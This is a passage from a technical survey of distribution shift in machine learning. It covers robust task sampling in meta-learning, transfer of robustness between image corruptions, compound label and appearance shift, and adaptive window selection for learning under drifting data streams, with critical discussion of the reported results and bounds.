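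In the image experiments, training on the measured worst half took 1.33 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.61 times the memory. The proposed method, MPTS, needed only 1.01 times the time and memory. It was also the most accurate on the worst tenth of ImageNet-S tasks, at 84.9%, compared with 83.9% for training on the measured worst half and 82.6% for ordinary training.

Hard tasks can also be bad teachers. In Lunar-Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land with an engine whose strength varies from task to task. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, report these average scores on the worst tenth of tasks, where higher is better:

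| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| All tasks equally | 185.5 |
| Measured worst tasks | 96.8 |
| MPTS | 251.8 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 265.8 |

Training on the worst tasks roughly halved the score on the worst tasks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues saw the same failure and attributed it to tasks that no policy can solve. Such tasks always have a high loss, so the learner keeps selecting them without improving. Their method adds an uncertainty bonus, which reduces the problem by spreading selection over more tasks.

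MPTS learns from losses measured before the latest update, but that update may have changed which tasks are hardest. Wen and colleagues correct for this delay by training their predictor to forecast the losses after the update. They also used it to choose arithmetic puzzles for training the language model Qwen3-4B, preferring puzzles the model solves about half the time. Accuracy on the harder of two test sets was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% with training on randomly chosen puzzles. This is a gain in learning efficiency, but the test doesn't involve a changed meta-distribution.

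### A learned adversary

The methods above select tasks from the training distribution. In *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, Wang, Qu and colleagues instead train a second network, the adversary, to generate a harder task distribution. The adversary is a normalizing flow, a network that applies a chain of reversible transformations. It reshapes the original distribution $p_0$ over task identifiers, the numbers that define a task (such as the height and phase of a sine curve), into a new distribution $p_\phi$.

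The learner, with parameters $\theta$, and the adversary, with parameters $\phi$, take turns improving against each other:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\phi}[\mathrm{loss}(\tau; \theta)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\phi).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls how far the adversary can move $p_\phi$ from $p_0$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two closer, which corresponds to a smaller uncertainty set.

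The resulting method is called AR-MAML. On sine curves with evenly spread identifiers, the mean squared errors were:

| Method | Original tasks, all | Original tasks, worst half | Adversary's tasks, all | Adversary's tasks, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.883 |
| DR-MAML | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| AR-MAML | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.671 |

AR-MAML's large lead on the adversary's tasks is weak evidence of general robustness, because those tasks come from the distribution its own adversary had produced by the end of training. Its smaller lead on the original tasks is more informative, but it doesn't hold in every experiment. When predicting the motion of pendulums with normally distributed mass and length, DR-MAML had the lower error on the original tasks, 0.574 against AR-MAML's 0.586.

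Developers can also use the adversary to see which tasks are difficult for the learner. For sine curves, it concentrated on large amplitudes and small phases. For pendulums, it avoided those that were heavy and long or light and short, which are easier to predict.

When the adversary had no limits ($\lambda = 0$), it produced only a narrow band of tasks, and the learner trained on them failed badly on the original distribution. The method also needs task identifiers that the adversary can vary. Wang, Qu and colleagues note that these may not exist in image classification, where no short list of numbers defines a task.

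### Environments absent from training

CVaR can't protect against an environment that the training distribution never produces. That environment's old share is $p_e = 0$, so its largest new share is $0/b = 0$, however small $b$ is. In practice, the same is true of an environment that exists but is missing from the sample.

Some distances allow new environments into the set. If a new environment takes a share $s$ and the old ones shrink in proportion, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q_{train} \,\|\, Q) = -\ln(1 - s)$. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore allows a share of up to 9.5%. But the learner has no data from the new environment and can't calculate its error there, so the formal guarantee is useless without a plausible version of that environment.

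In a Lunar-Lander test, Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained policies on engine strengths from 4 to 20 and tested them on strengths from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All the methods struggled on the hard tasks outside the training range, though MPTS did best. The policy trained on the half of tasks with the worst measured performance was erratic and generalised poorly even to the easier tasks outside that range.

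### Choosing the uncertainty set after deployment

DiAMetR, which Ajay and colleagues proposed in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, addresses both problems. It deals with absent environments by generating new tasks during training, and with uncertainty sets of the wrong size by choosing the set only after deployment.

It trains agents that learn from rewards, such as a robot that has to find a hidden target. The agents learn a meta-policy, a strategy for exploring a new task and then using what the exploration revealed. Failure is measured by regret, here the reward of the best possible policy for the task minus the reward the agent earns. In principle, regret also handles unsolvable tasks, since even the best policy earns nothing on them. However, the adversary in the practical algorithm uses plain rewards instead of regret.

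To generate new tasks, DiAMetR first learns a compact code $z$ for the training tasks and a decoder that turns any $z$ into a reward function or a set of physical dynamics. Typical training tasks have codes near the centre of a bell curve. An adversary then moves the distribution of codes outwards, within a limit $\varepsilon$, towards tasks on which the current meta-policy does badly. In a navigation test, the decoder generated targets outside the circle that contained all the training targets, and a larger $\varepsilon$ put more targets there.

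Ajay and colleagues repeat this for a series of limits, starting from $\varepsilon = 0$, and get one meta-policy for each. They use a simplified search problem to explain why they need several. An agent tries places until it finds the goal, then goes straight there in later episodes. Its regret is the expected number of tries. They prove that the best exploration strategy tries each place with probability proportional to the square root of how often the goal is there.

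Suppose there are 10 places nearby and 90 far away. The formula then gives these expected numbers of tries:

| Exploration prepared for | No distant goals | 10% distant goals | 50% distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distant goals | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 10% distant goals | 20 | 36 | 100 |
| 50% distant goals | 40 | 48 | 80 |

An agent that prepares for many distant goals needs four times as many tries as necessary if all the goals turn out to be near, but an agent that prepares for none never finds a distant one. None of the sets of goals compared is best for every size of shift, so a developer who has to fix the set in advance has to guess how large the shift will be.

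DiAMetR chooses among its meta-policies by trial, using Thompson sampling. It runs one meta-policy on a new task for a few episodes, usually two, and records the reward. Then it picks again, favouring the meta-policies that have produced more reward so far. The experiments ran this procedure for 250 rounds. It converges on the best meta-policy available, but that one can still perform poorly if the new tasks are unlike any the decoder generated.

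The main experiments used simulated robots. In one, a four-legged robot trained with targets up to 0.5 units away and then had to find targets in rings between 0.5 and 0.7 units away. DiAMetR matched or beat three earlier methods on every test distribution. As the test distributions moved further from training, its performance fell but its lead grew. The other methods also received 250 rounds of practice on the new tasks. A version of DiAMetR fixed to the largest set did worse when the shift was small, as expected from the search problem.

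Choosing the set after deployment mattered less in some settings. When the four-legged robot received a continuous signal of its distance from the target, a fixed medium-sized set did just as well. The signal presumably makes wide exploration easier, because the robot no longer has to find the target by chance.

Ajay and colleagues also tried meta-policies that each specialise in a separate ring of distances. These policies succeeded almost every time when the test targets lay in a single ring, but did no better than RL², an earlier method, when the targets filled the whole disc. Even a family of sets therefore relies on a guess about the form of the shift. The decoder relies on another, because it is designed for tasks that differ only in the location of the target or in a constant push such as wind. A general-purpose decoder gave worse results.

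Choosing between uncertainty sets after deployment requires feedback. DiAMetR needs the reward from each trial and assumes that the new task distribution is unknown but fixed. For a simple navigation robot, 250 rounds took 30,000 time steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed a million or more to solve the new tasks. If the distribution changes again during those rounds, the recorded rewards come from a mixture of old and new conditions. Failed trials also have to be tolerable, which is easier in a simulator than in a hospital. A roadside camera that gets no feedback on its labels has no rewards to compare, so it can't use this method.

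## Kinds of shift not seen in training

A robust method protects only against the environments in its uncertainty set, so a deployed model can still encounter a kind of shift that nobody planned for. The model's accuracy then depends on whether its robustness to the kinds that were planned for extends to the new one. Predicting this requires some idea of when two shifts are of the same kind.

### When two shifts are of the same kind

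Sorting shifts by which component of the joint distribution changes is too coarse to predict whether training a classifier on blurred photographs will help it in fog. Blur and fog would count as the same kind of shift, covariate shift, but so would every other change in appearance, from snow to a cracked lens.

A finer test asks which factor changes. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a study from DeepMind, describe each image by a list of attributes $y^1, \ldots, y^K$, such as colour, shape or hospital. One of the attributes is the label. The joint distribution is then

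$$p(x, y^{1:K}) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}),$$

and they assume that only the first factor differs between training and test. On this view, two shifts are of the same kind if they change the same attribute. Blur and fog count as one kind if the list has a single attribute for image quality, and as two if it separates focus from weather. Nothing in the framework settles which list is right.

A third test compares the effects of the two shifts on the model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, pass images through a trained network before and after an alteration $t$ and average the change in the last hidden layer:

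$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)].$$

Two alterations are similar if the average changes they produce are close together. The distance between a corruption and a training scheme that alters images at random is the distance from the corruption to the nearest of many sampled alterations. The measure uses the nearest sample because a network needs few relevant examples. For networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images had that noise.

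Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes, built from nine simple alterations, on 15 corruptions of small photographs. For 12 of the corruptions, error had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the distance between the training alterations and the corruption. Some similarities did not follow the usual names. Overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and training on such overlays reduced errors on motion blur. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, acted more like noise than blur.

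Fog is one of the cases where the measure fails. AutoAugment is a training scheme that includes blur and contrast changes, but its distance from fog doesn't predict its error on fog, so the question about blur and fog remains open. The test also needs samples of the new corruption, which a developer doesn't have if the corruption is unforeseen.

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as vectors so that it can match them. As corruptions became more severe, the image vectors moved closer together, both within and between classes, and accuracy fell as the classes became harder to separate. At this level of detail, many corruptions have the same effect on CLIP, even if a finer measure would distinguish them.

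### From one image corruption to another

Early experiments found very little transfer between corruptions. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 classes, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Networks trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

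Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to one they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on the eight distortions they had seen but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing one. A network trained on the missing distortion scored above 70%.

Later training schemes did much better on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs. Mintun and colleagues checked whether the improvement extended further. They built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that were least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure, and set the severity so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on both sets. The table gives the error in per cent:

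| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. Its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix, which blends several simple alterations, kept 5.3 points of its 8.9-point advantage, which suggests that a broader mix of alterations transfers better. Results also varied widely between corruptions. With two of the ten corruptions excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

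Preparing for one kind of shift can make a model worse at others. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which alter an image to cause an error. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against five types of attack. Training against stronger elastic deformations, which warp the image, generally raised accuracy on strong warps but lowered it on the other four types.

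*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests networks on six attacks they never trained on, including simulated fog and snow. Robustness to each attack is scored as a percentage of the best accuracy achievable by training against that attack. The networks trained against an attack that can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 4 to 32 increased the score on this attack from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the mean score on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8, which was still above the 14.0 of a network without such training. Testing only on the training attack would therefore have favoured the network that was less robust to the unseen attacks.

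### New attributes and new contexts

Corruptions are only one way in which images can change. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, under three types of shift:

- In spurious correlation, an attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test.
- In low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- In unseen data shift, some values are missing from training altogether.

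Unseen data shift is the closest to a new kind of shift, but it is a mild version because the definition requires at least two other values of the attribute in training, so that the model can learn to ignore the attribute. For example, a model might be trained on blue and green shapes and tested on red ones. The definition excludes shifts in an attribute that was constant throughout training.

No method was best in every case. Under unseen data shift, pretraining on ImageNet and altering the training images in standard ways ranked highest overall, but pretraining wasn't the best choice for tumour images from new hospitals or animal photographs from new cameras. Under spurious correlation, a learned image editor that changes one attribute and keeps the rest gave the best results. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple objects but reduced accuracy on the tumour images,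 presumably because they disturb useful information.

Robustness depends on the task as well as the shift. With simple coloured shapes, every method named the colour of unseen shapes perfectly, but not every method could perfectly name shapes in unseen colours. Wiles and colleagues also chose each method's settings using validation data that resembled the test data, or at least came from outside the training environments. Developers don't have such data for a shift they haven't foreseen.

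In *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022), objects appear in new surroundings. The dataset sorts photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context, such as cats near a sink or dogs with a surfboard. A distance $d$ between two contexts is small when they often share images, as sinks and taps do.

One task was to tell cats from dogs. The test images showed dogs near shelves, and the cats in training were always on sofas or beds. Liang and Zou varied only the training images of dogs, from dogs with cabinets and beds ($d = 0.44$) to dogs with boats and surfboards ($d = 1.43$). They built three other tasks in the same way and compared plain training (ERM) with four methods designed for new environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best of the four other methods in each case:

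| Task | Smallest shift, ERM | Smallest shift, best other | Largest shift, ERM | Largest shift, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 84.4 | 83.7 (GroupDRO) | 24.0 | 34.1 (IRM) |
| Buses and trucks | 95.0 | 94.4 (CDANN) | 60.9 | 66.5 (GroupDRO) |
| Elephants and horses | 96.4 | 94.3 (IRM) | 72.9 | 77.9 (CDANN) |
| Bowls and cups | 88.8 | 88.3 (IRM) | 27.6 | 40.4 (IRM) |

Plain training did best at the smallest distance in all four tasks. At the largest distance another method always beat it, but which one varied by task, so a developer wouldn't have known which to choose. The differences are also less certain than they seem. The dog test had only 129 images, so the ten-point gap in the first row is a difference of 13 images.

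With two possible answers, an accuracy of 24% means that the model labelled most of the dogs as cats, probably because indoor backgrounds went with cats in training and these dogs were pictured with shelves. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), who use MetaShift as one of their benchmarks in *HSFM*, argue that such failures often come from a network's final layer, while the earlier layers still contain the information needed for the right answer. Their method retrains only the final layer, guided by hard validation examples, so it needs some examples in which the misleading clue fails.

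### When label frequencies and appearance change together

A new kind of shift can also be a combination of familiar ones. In a compound shift, the label frequencies $P(y)$ and the appearance of each class $P(x \mid y)$ change at the same time. A model that handles each change alone can still fail when both occur together.

Suppose that in clear weather the roadside classifier recognises 90% of lorries and mistakes 10% of cars for lorries. If lorries make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic, it labels a share $0.1 + 0.8\pi$ of vehicles as lorries. An operator can correct for a label shift by solving this formula for $\pi$. For example, if the classifier labels 42% of vehicles as lorries, the true share is 40%. In fog, the classifier recognises only 60% of lorries but still mistakes 10% of cars for lorries. If the true share is still 40%, it labels 30% of vehicles as lorries, and the operator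 wrongly concludes that the share is 25%. The correction fails because it relies on each class looking the same as before.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, derive a bound that treats the two changes separately:

$$R_{new} \le R_{old} + \sum_c |\pi_{new}(c) - \pi_{old}(c)|\,R_{old,c} + L \sum_c \pi_{new}(c)\,W(P_{new,c}, P_{old,c}).$$

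$R$ is the average loss, $R_{old,c}$ is the loss on class $c$ in the training environments, and $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$. $W$ is the distance between the features of class $c$ in the new and old environments, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The first sum is small if the model does well on every class, even when the class shares change a lot. The second sum is small if each class has similar features in all environments.

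Their training method, RC-ALIGN, tries to reduce both sums by rehearsing on the training environments:

1. Set one environment aside as a stand-in for the new one.
2. In the remaining environments, calculate the average feature vector of each class in each environment.
3. Make a temporary update that lowers the classification loss and moves each example's features towards the averages for its class in the other environments. Blending the features of different examples makes this step more stable.
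4. Measure the classification loss of the updated model on the environment set aside, and use it to improve the original parameters.

The theory gives less support to step 3 than Yeom and colleagues suggest. They prove that the average distance $W$ is at most the sum of the alignment loss, the scatter of the features and the diameter of the feature space. But $W$ can never exceed the diameter, so the inequality would hold however large the alignment loss was. Their experimental evidence is better. On VLCS, a benchmark made from four photo collections, the alignment loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap between error in a new environment and error in the training environments.

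On four standard benchmarks with one environment held out, RC-ALIGN averaged 73.0%, against 68.9% for ERM and 72.6% for the best earlier method listed. Yeom and colleagues then tested compound shift on five long-tailed datasets, where a few classes supply most of the images and the class frequencies differ between environments. This table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: best earlier method | Average: RC-ALIGN | Worst environment: ERM | Worst environment: best earlier method | Worst environment: RC-ALIGN |
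|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS-MLT | 76.3 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| PACS-MLT | 97.1 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
| OfficeHome-MLT | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| TerraInc-MLT | 75.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 |
| DomainNet-MLT | 58.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 29.4 | 33.4 | 33.8 |

RC-ALIGN had the highest average on all five datasets and the best worst-environment accuracy on four. But it is doubtful whether these tests involve new environments. ERM scores 97.1% on PACS-MLT and only 85.5% on ordinary PACS, although the long-tailed version should be harder. Yeom and colleagues took the results for the other methods from a 2022 paper, which may have tested them on new images from the training environments. In that case the table mainly measures robustness to changed label frequencies, and the comparison is fair only if RC-ALIGN was tested the same way.

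On ordinary VLCS, ERM reached 64.3% in the worst environment. Adding only the alignment loss raised this to 66.9%, and the full method reached 68.5%. The alignment loss, the simplest component, thus provides more than half of the gain. The full method takes 1.45 times as long to train as ERM.

### The argument from broad pretraining

The networks that failed on unfamiliar noise in 2018 had trained on a limited set of photographs. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of images or more, which include fog, blur, dust and most other things that people photograph. If a model has already seen almost every kind of shift, new kinds are rare after deployment, and most changes only make some familiar environments more common.

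Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large set of web images, and easily found pictures that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Models trained on such data also do well on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested a network pretrained on about a billion images and found an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ten corruptions they chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Unlike Patch Gaussian, the network kept almost all of its advantage on these new corruptions.

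The objection is that pretraining exposes a model to more kinds of shift, but not necessarily to all of them. A high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the model has seen blur before, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a corruption that is missing from the web. Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. On a standard measure of the difference between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

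They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The models' scores were close together on the familiar corruptions in ImageNet-C but far apart on the new distortions, where average accuracy was also much lower. This supports the objection. But the best models matched or beat the best human observers, which is hard to explain by familiarity alone. Some large models evidently learn ways of recognising objects that also work on distortions they have rarely or never seen.

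Seeing a corruption in training doesn't ensure robustness to it either. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that a CLIP model pretrained on LAION data still loses accuracy on ImageNet-C, even when the text prompt names the corruption. Architecture matters too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Tu and co-authors, who tested 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the image encoder's architecture.

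The benefit of more data also varies with the kind of shift. Kang and colleagues tested a network with the same design and pretraining as the one that did so well in Mintun and colleagues' tests. Against the six unforeseen attacks, its mean score was 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same architecture trained on about a thousandth of the data. AugMix, which needs no extra photographs, raised the score of a smaller network from 13.2 to 23.2.

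Large models can also lose general robustness when developers prepare them for one kind of shift. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with versions fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. The fine-tuned versions did worse in most cases under difficult natural variation. The 2019 experiments showed a similar trade-off in much smaller networks.

Broad pretraining makes new kinds of covariate shift less common and often less harmful, but a developer can't infer robustness to a particular shift from the size of the training set. Pretraining offers less protection against concept shift, because a model can't work out a new labelling rule from familiar images alone.

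## Changes in how fast and how often the data drift

A model can learn a new labelling rule from recent examples with correct labels. If the rule keeps changing, older examples become misleading, and how far back the training data should go depends on the drift rate. A model whose training window was chosen during slow drift will rely on stale examples once the drift speeds up.

### How many recent examples to use

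Suppose a learner trains on the $r$ most recent examples in a stream, its window. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of its class of predictors. Let $D$ be the drift rate, measured here as the most that any predictor's error can change in one time step. The learner's excess error is its error on the current distribution minus that of the best predictor in the class. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe a trade-off between two sources of this error:

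$$\text{excess error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{v}{r}} + rD.$$

The statistical error, $\sqrt{v/r}$, comes from having few examples and shrinks as the window grows. The drift error, $rD$, comes from stale examples, since the distribution may move by as much as $rD$ in $r$ steps. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it is useful for comparing windows but doesn't predict actual error rates.

The sum is smallest at $r = (v/4D^2)^{1/3}$. For $v = 10$, it gives these values:

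| Drift rate $D$ | Window $r$ | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 630 (best) | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 630 (unchanged) | 0.126 | 0.630 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 136 (best) | 0.271 | 0.136 | 0.41 |
| 0.00001 | 630 (unchanged) | 0.126 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 0.00001 | 2,924 (best) | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.09 |

If the drift becomes ten times as fast, the error quadruples if the learner keeps its old window, but only about doubles if it switches to the best new one. If the drift slows to a tenth of its original speed, the old window gives a lower error than before, although a longer one would do better.

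Even when the new drift rate is known, shortening the window immediately isn't always best. Shortly after the drift speeds up, most of the last 630 examples still come from the slow period. After $n$ fast steps, the old window's error is about $0.189 + 0.0009n$, which stays below 0.41 for roughly the first 240 steps. The best window therefore depends on how far the distribution has moved recently, not only on the current drift rate.

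Most earlier algorithms needed an upper bound on $D$ in advance. The learner can't measure the drift directly, because it receives only one example from each distribution in the stream. A developer choosing how often to reset a self-updating model has a similar problem.

### Keeping the longest window that one rule can fit

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, check whether a single predictor can still explain the recent labels, which avoids the need to measure the drift. In their setting, the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The correct rule can change by any amount at every step, but it always belongs to the learner's class, and the labels contain no mistakes. Let $D_t$ be a bound on the probability that the rules at steps $t-1$ and $t$ disagree on a random input.

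At each time $T$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For a window of length $r$, look for a predictor that makes few mistakes on the whole window and on every shorter stretch that ends at the present. On a stretch of length $r'$, "few" means fewer than $K(v\log(r'/v) + \log(1/\delta))$, where $K$ is a constant.
2. Find the longest window for which such a predictor exists.
3. Within that window, choose the predictor whose mistakes are lowest relative to this allowance on its worst stretch.

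The allowance grows much more slowly than the window. If the rule has changed a lot, no single predictor can stay within the allowance over a long window, so the algorithm chooses a shorter one.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error at time $T$ is at most of the order of

$$\min_{r < T}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=T-r}^{T-1}\;\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} D_j \;+\; \frac{v\log(r/v) + \log(1/\delta)}{r}\right].$$

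The inner sum is the total drift between step $i$ and the present, and the outer sum averages this over the window. The rest of the bound is statistical error. Because the bound takes the minimum over all windows, the learner does about as well as if it had known every $D_j$ and picked the window with the best bound.

The proof compares the chosen predictor with the current correct rule on the longest recent stretch where that rule stays within the mistake allowance. The algorithm's window is at least as long, so the chosen predictor also makes few mistakes on that stretch. The two therefore disagree on only a few of its examples and, by a standard result on VC dimension, must also disagree rarely on new inputs.

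This stretch also isn't needlessly short. If it doesn't reach back to the start of the stream, the current rule must have exceeded the allowance on a slightly longer stretch. The older rules therefore differed substantially from the current one, so any much longer window would have had a large drift error.

Clean labels make the problem easier because the statistical error is about $v/r$ instead of $\sqrt{v/r}$. Under a constant drift rate, the best error is about $\sqrt{vD}$ with clean labels, apart from a logarithmic factor, and about $(vD)^{1/3}$ with noisy labels. For $v = 10$ and $D = 0.0001$, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.1.

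The theorem also covers abrupt changes, including complete reversals of the rule. If the rule last changed $t$ steps ago, the learner can use a window of length $t$, with an error of roughly $v/t$. With $v = 10$ and a change every 1,000 steps, the average error is about 6%. With a change every 100 steps, it is about 33%, because the learner spends much more of its time with few relevant examples. Constants and logarithms would alter these figures, but even a learner that adapts well makes more mistakes when the rule changes more often.

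Hanneke and colleagues show that if the average drift per step falls towards zero, the share of mistakes does too. For some classes of predictors, this condition is also necessary. In their example, a line through the centre of a circle separates two labels. A coin toss at each step decides how the line turns, so no learner can know its exact position. If the turns don't become smaller or rarer on average, every learner keeps making mistakes at some positive rate.

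The algorithm can be slow because finding a predictor with few mistakes is computationally hard for many classes of predictors. Hanneke and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for linear classifiers, but it assumes a particular input distribution and a constant drift rate. Its settings depend on that rate, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown, changing rate.

### Doubling the window until its halves disagree

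Mazzetto and Upfal allow noisy labels and changes in the inputs. Their examples still have to be independent draws. The algorithm starts with $r = 1$ and repeats a comparison:

1. Measure the distance between the latest $r$ examples and the latest $2r$. This is the largest difference between the two sets in the error rate of any predictor in the class.
2. If the distance is at most $4S(r)$, double $r$ and return to step 1. $S(r)$ is an allowance for random noise, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$.
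3. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest $r$ examples.

The latest $2r$ examples include the latest $r$, so the distance between the two sets is half the difference between the newer and older halves. For many classes of predictors, the learner can calculate this distance with ordinary training, by flipping the labels in the newer half, keeping those in the older half, and looking for the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes on both together. If the halves follow the same rule, the flipped labels contradict the older ones and every predictor does badly on the combined data, but if they follow opposite rules, flipping makes the halves agree and one predictor may fit both.

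Write $\|P - Q\|$ for the same distance between two distributions. The theorem for classification states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\min_{r \le T}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{r}} + \max_{t<r}\|P_T - P_{T-t}\| + \sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\right].$$

Trying many window lengths adds the small term with two logarithms to the bound. Like the theorem by Hanneke and colleagues, the bound applies to the error at a particular moment, whereas a regret guarantee would compare total losses.

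Doubling the window can increase the drift error by at most the distance between the average distributions of the latest $r$ and $2r$ steps. The learner can estimate this distance from its examples, so it doesn't have to estimate the drift error itself. If the distance is small, doubling lowers the statistical error enough that the overall bound gets no worse. If it is large, the distribution must have moved by more than $S(r)$ within the last $2r$ steps. The bound for any window of $2r$ or more examples then includes a drift error of at least this size, so a longer window couldn't have improved the result by more than a constant factor.

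That factor is roughly 20 in the proof, which matters for short windows. The distance between the two sets can't exceed a half. If $S(r) = \sqrt{10/r}$, as in the worked example, the threshold $4S(r)$ stays above a half until $r$ reaches 640, so the algorithm can't stop at any window shorter than 1,024, even though the best window under fast drift was 136. A practical version would need a more sensitive threshold, which the proof wouldn't directly cover.

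Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can beat a method that knows only the drift rate. Suppose the labels in one small region flip at odd steps and those in another flip at even steps. The distribution moves by $D$ at every step but keeps coming back, so old examples never become very misleading. A method that assumes the distribution keeps moving away uses a short window and guarantees an error of about $D^{1/3}$. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can use the whole history, and its error falls to about $D$ as the stream gets longer. In the terms of the opening section, this drift has a large path length, but its magnitude stays small.

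Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound that nearly matches their upper bound. For any limits on how far the distribution has moved over each past stretch, every algorithm has an error of about that order on some stream within those limits. The lower bound holds even for algorithms that know the limits in advance, so that knowledge can't greatly improve the worst case.

The assumptions of the two algorithms differ as follows:

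| | Hanneke and colleagues | Mazzetto and Upfal |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | The labelling rule | The inputs and the labelling rule |
| Labels | Always correct, and some predictor in the class fits them | May contain noise |
| Evidence of drift | No single predictor fits the window | Error rates differ between the halves |
| Best error under constant drift, without constants | $\sqrt{vD}$, with a logarithmic factor | $(vD)^{1/3}$ |

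Both methods need the correct labels of recent examples, so a roadside camera that receives no labels can't use either one to update its classifier. The camera's images are also unlikely to meet the requirement that examples be independent, because successive images often show the same vehicle or patch of fog.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) addresses another weakness of the 2023 algorithm. To estimate the shares of $k$ categories, the 2023 algorithm requires $k$ in advance and assumes a statistical error of $\sqrt{k/r}$. An online shop may have 1,000 products but make nearly all its sales from ten of them. With $r = 1{,}000$, the formula gives an error of 1 for 1,000 products and 0.1 for ten. The new algorithm estimates the error from the sales themselves, so it can use a window suited to the products people actually buy. It also allows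 new products to appear, which the older algorithm does not.

### Detecting a volatility shift

The change points in abrupt drift can come closer together while each jump stays the same size. For example, the valley's fog and rain might start to alternate every day instead of every four days. Huang, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Volatility Shift in Data Streams*, named the frequency of change points "stream volatility" and introduced a method to detect changes in it.

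In the method described in *Characterizing Drifts for Proactive Drift Detection in Data Streams* (Chen, 2016), a classifier labels the stream, and a drift detector reports a change point whenever the classifier's error rate changes significantly. The volatility detector receives only the intervals between change points. It keeps the latest intervals in a buffer and a sample of older ones in a reservoir. When a new interval arrives, the oldest interval in the buffer moves to the reservoir and replaces a random one there.

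The method then calculates the ratio

$$\frac{\text{variance of intervals in the buffer}}{\text{variance of intervals in the reservoir}}.$$

The test reports a volatility shift if the ratio rises above $1 + \beta$ or falls below $1 - \beta$. The user chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the test more sensitive.

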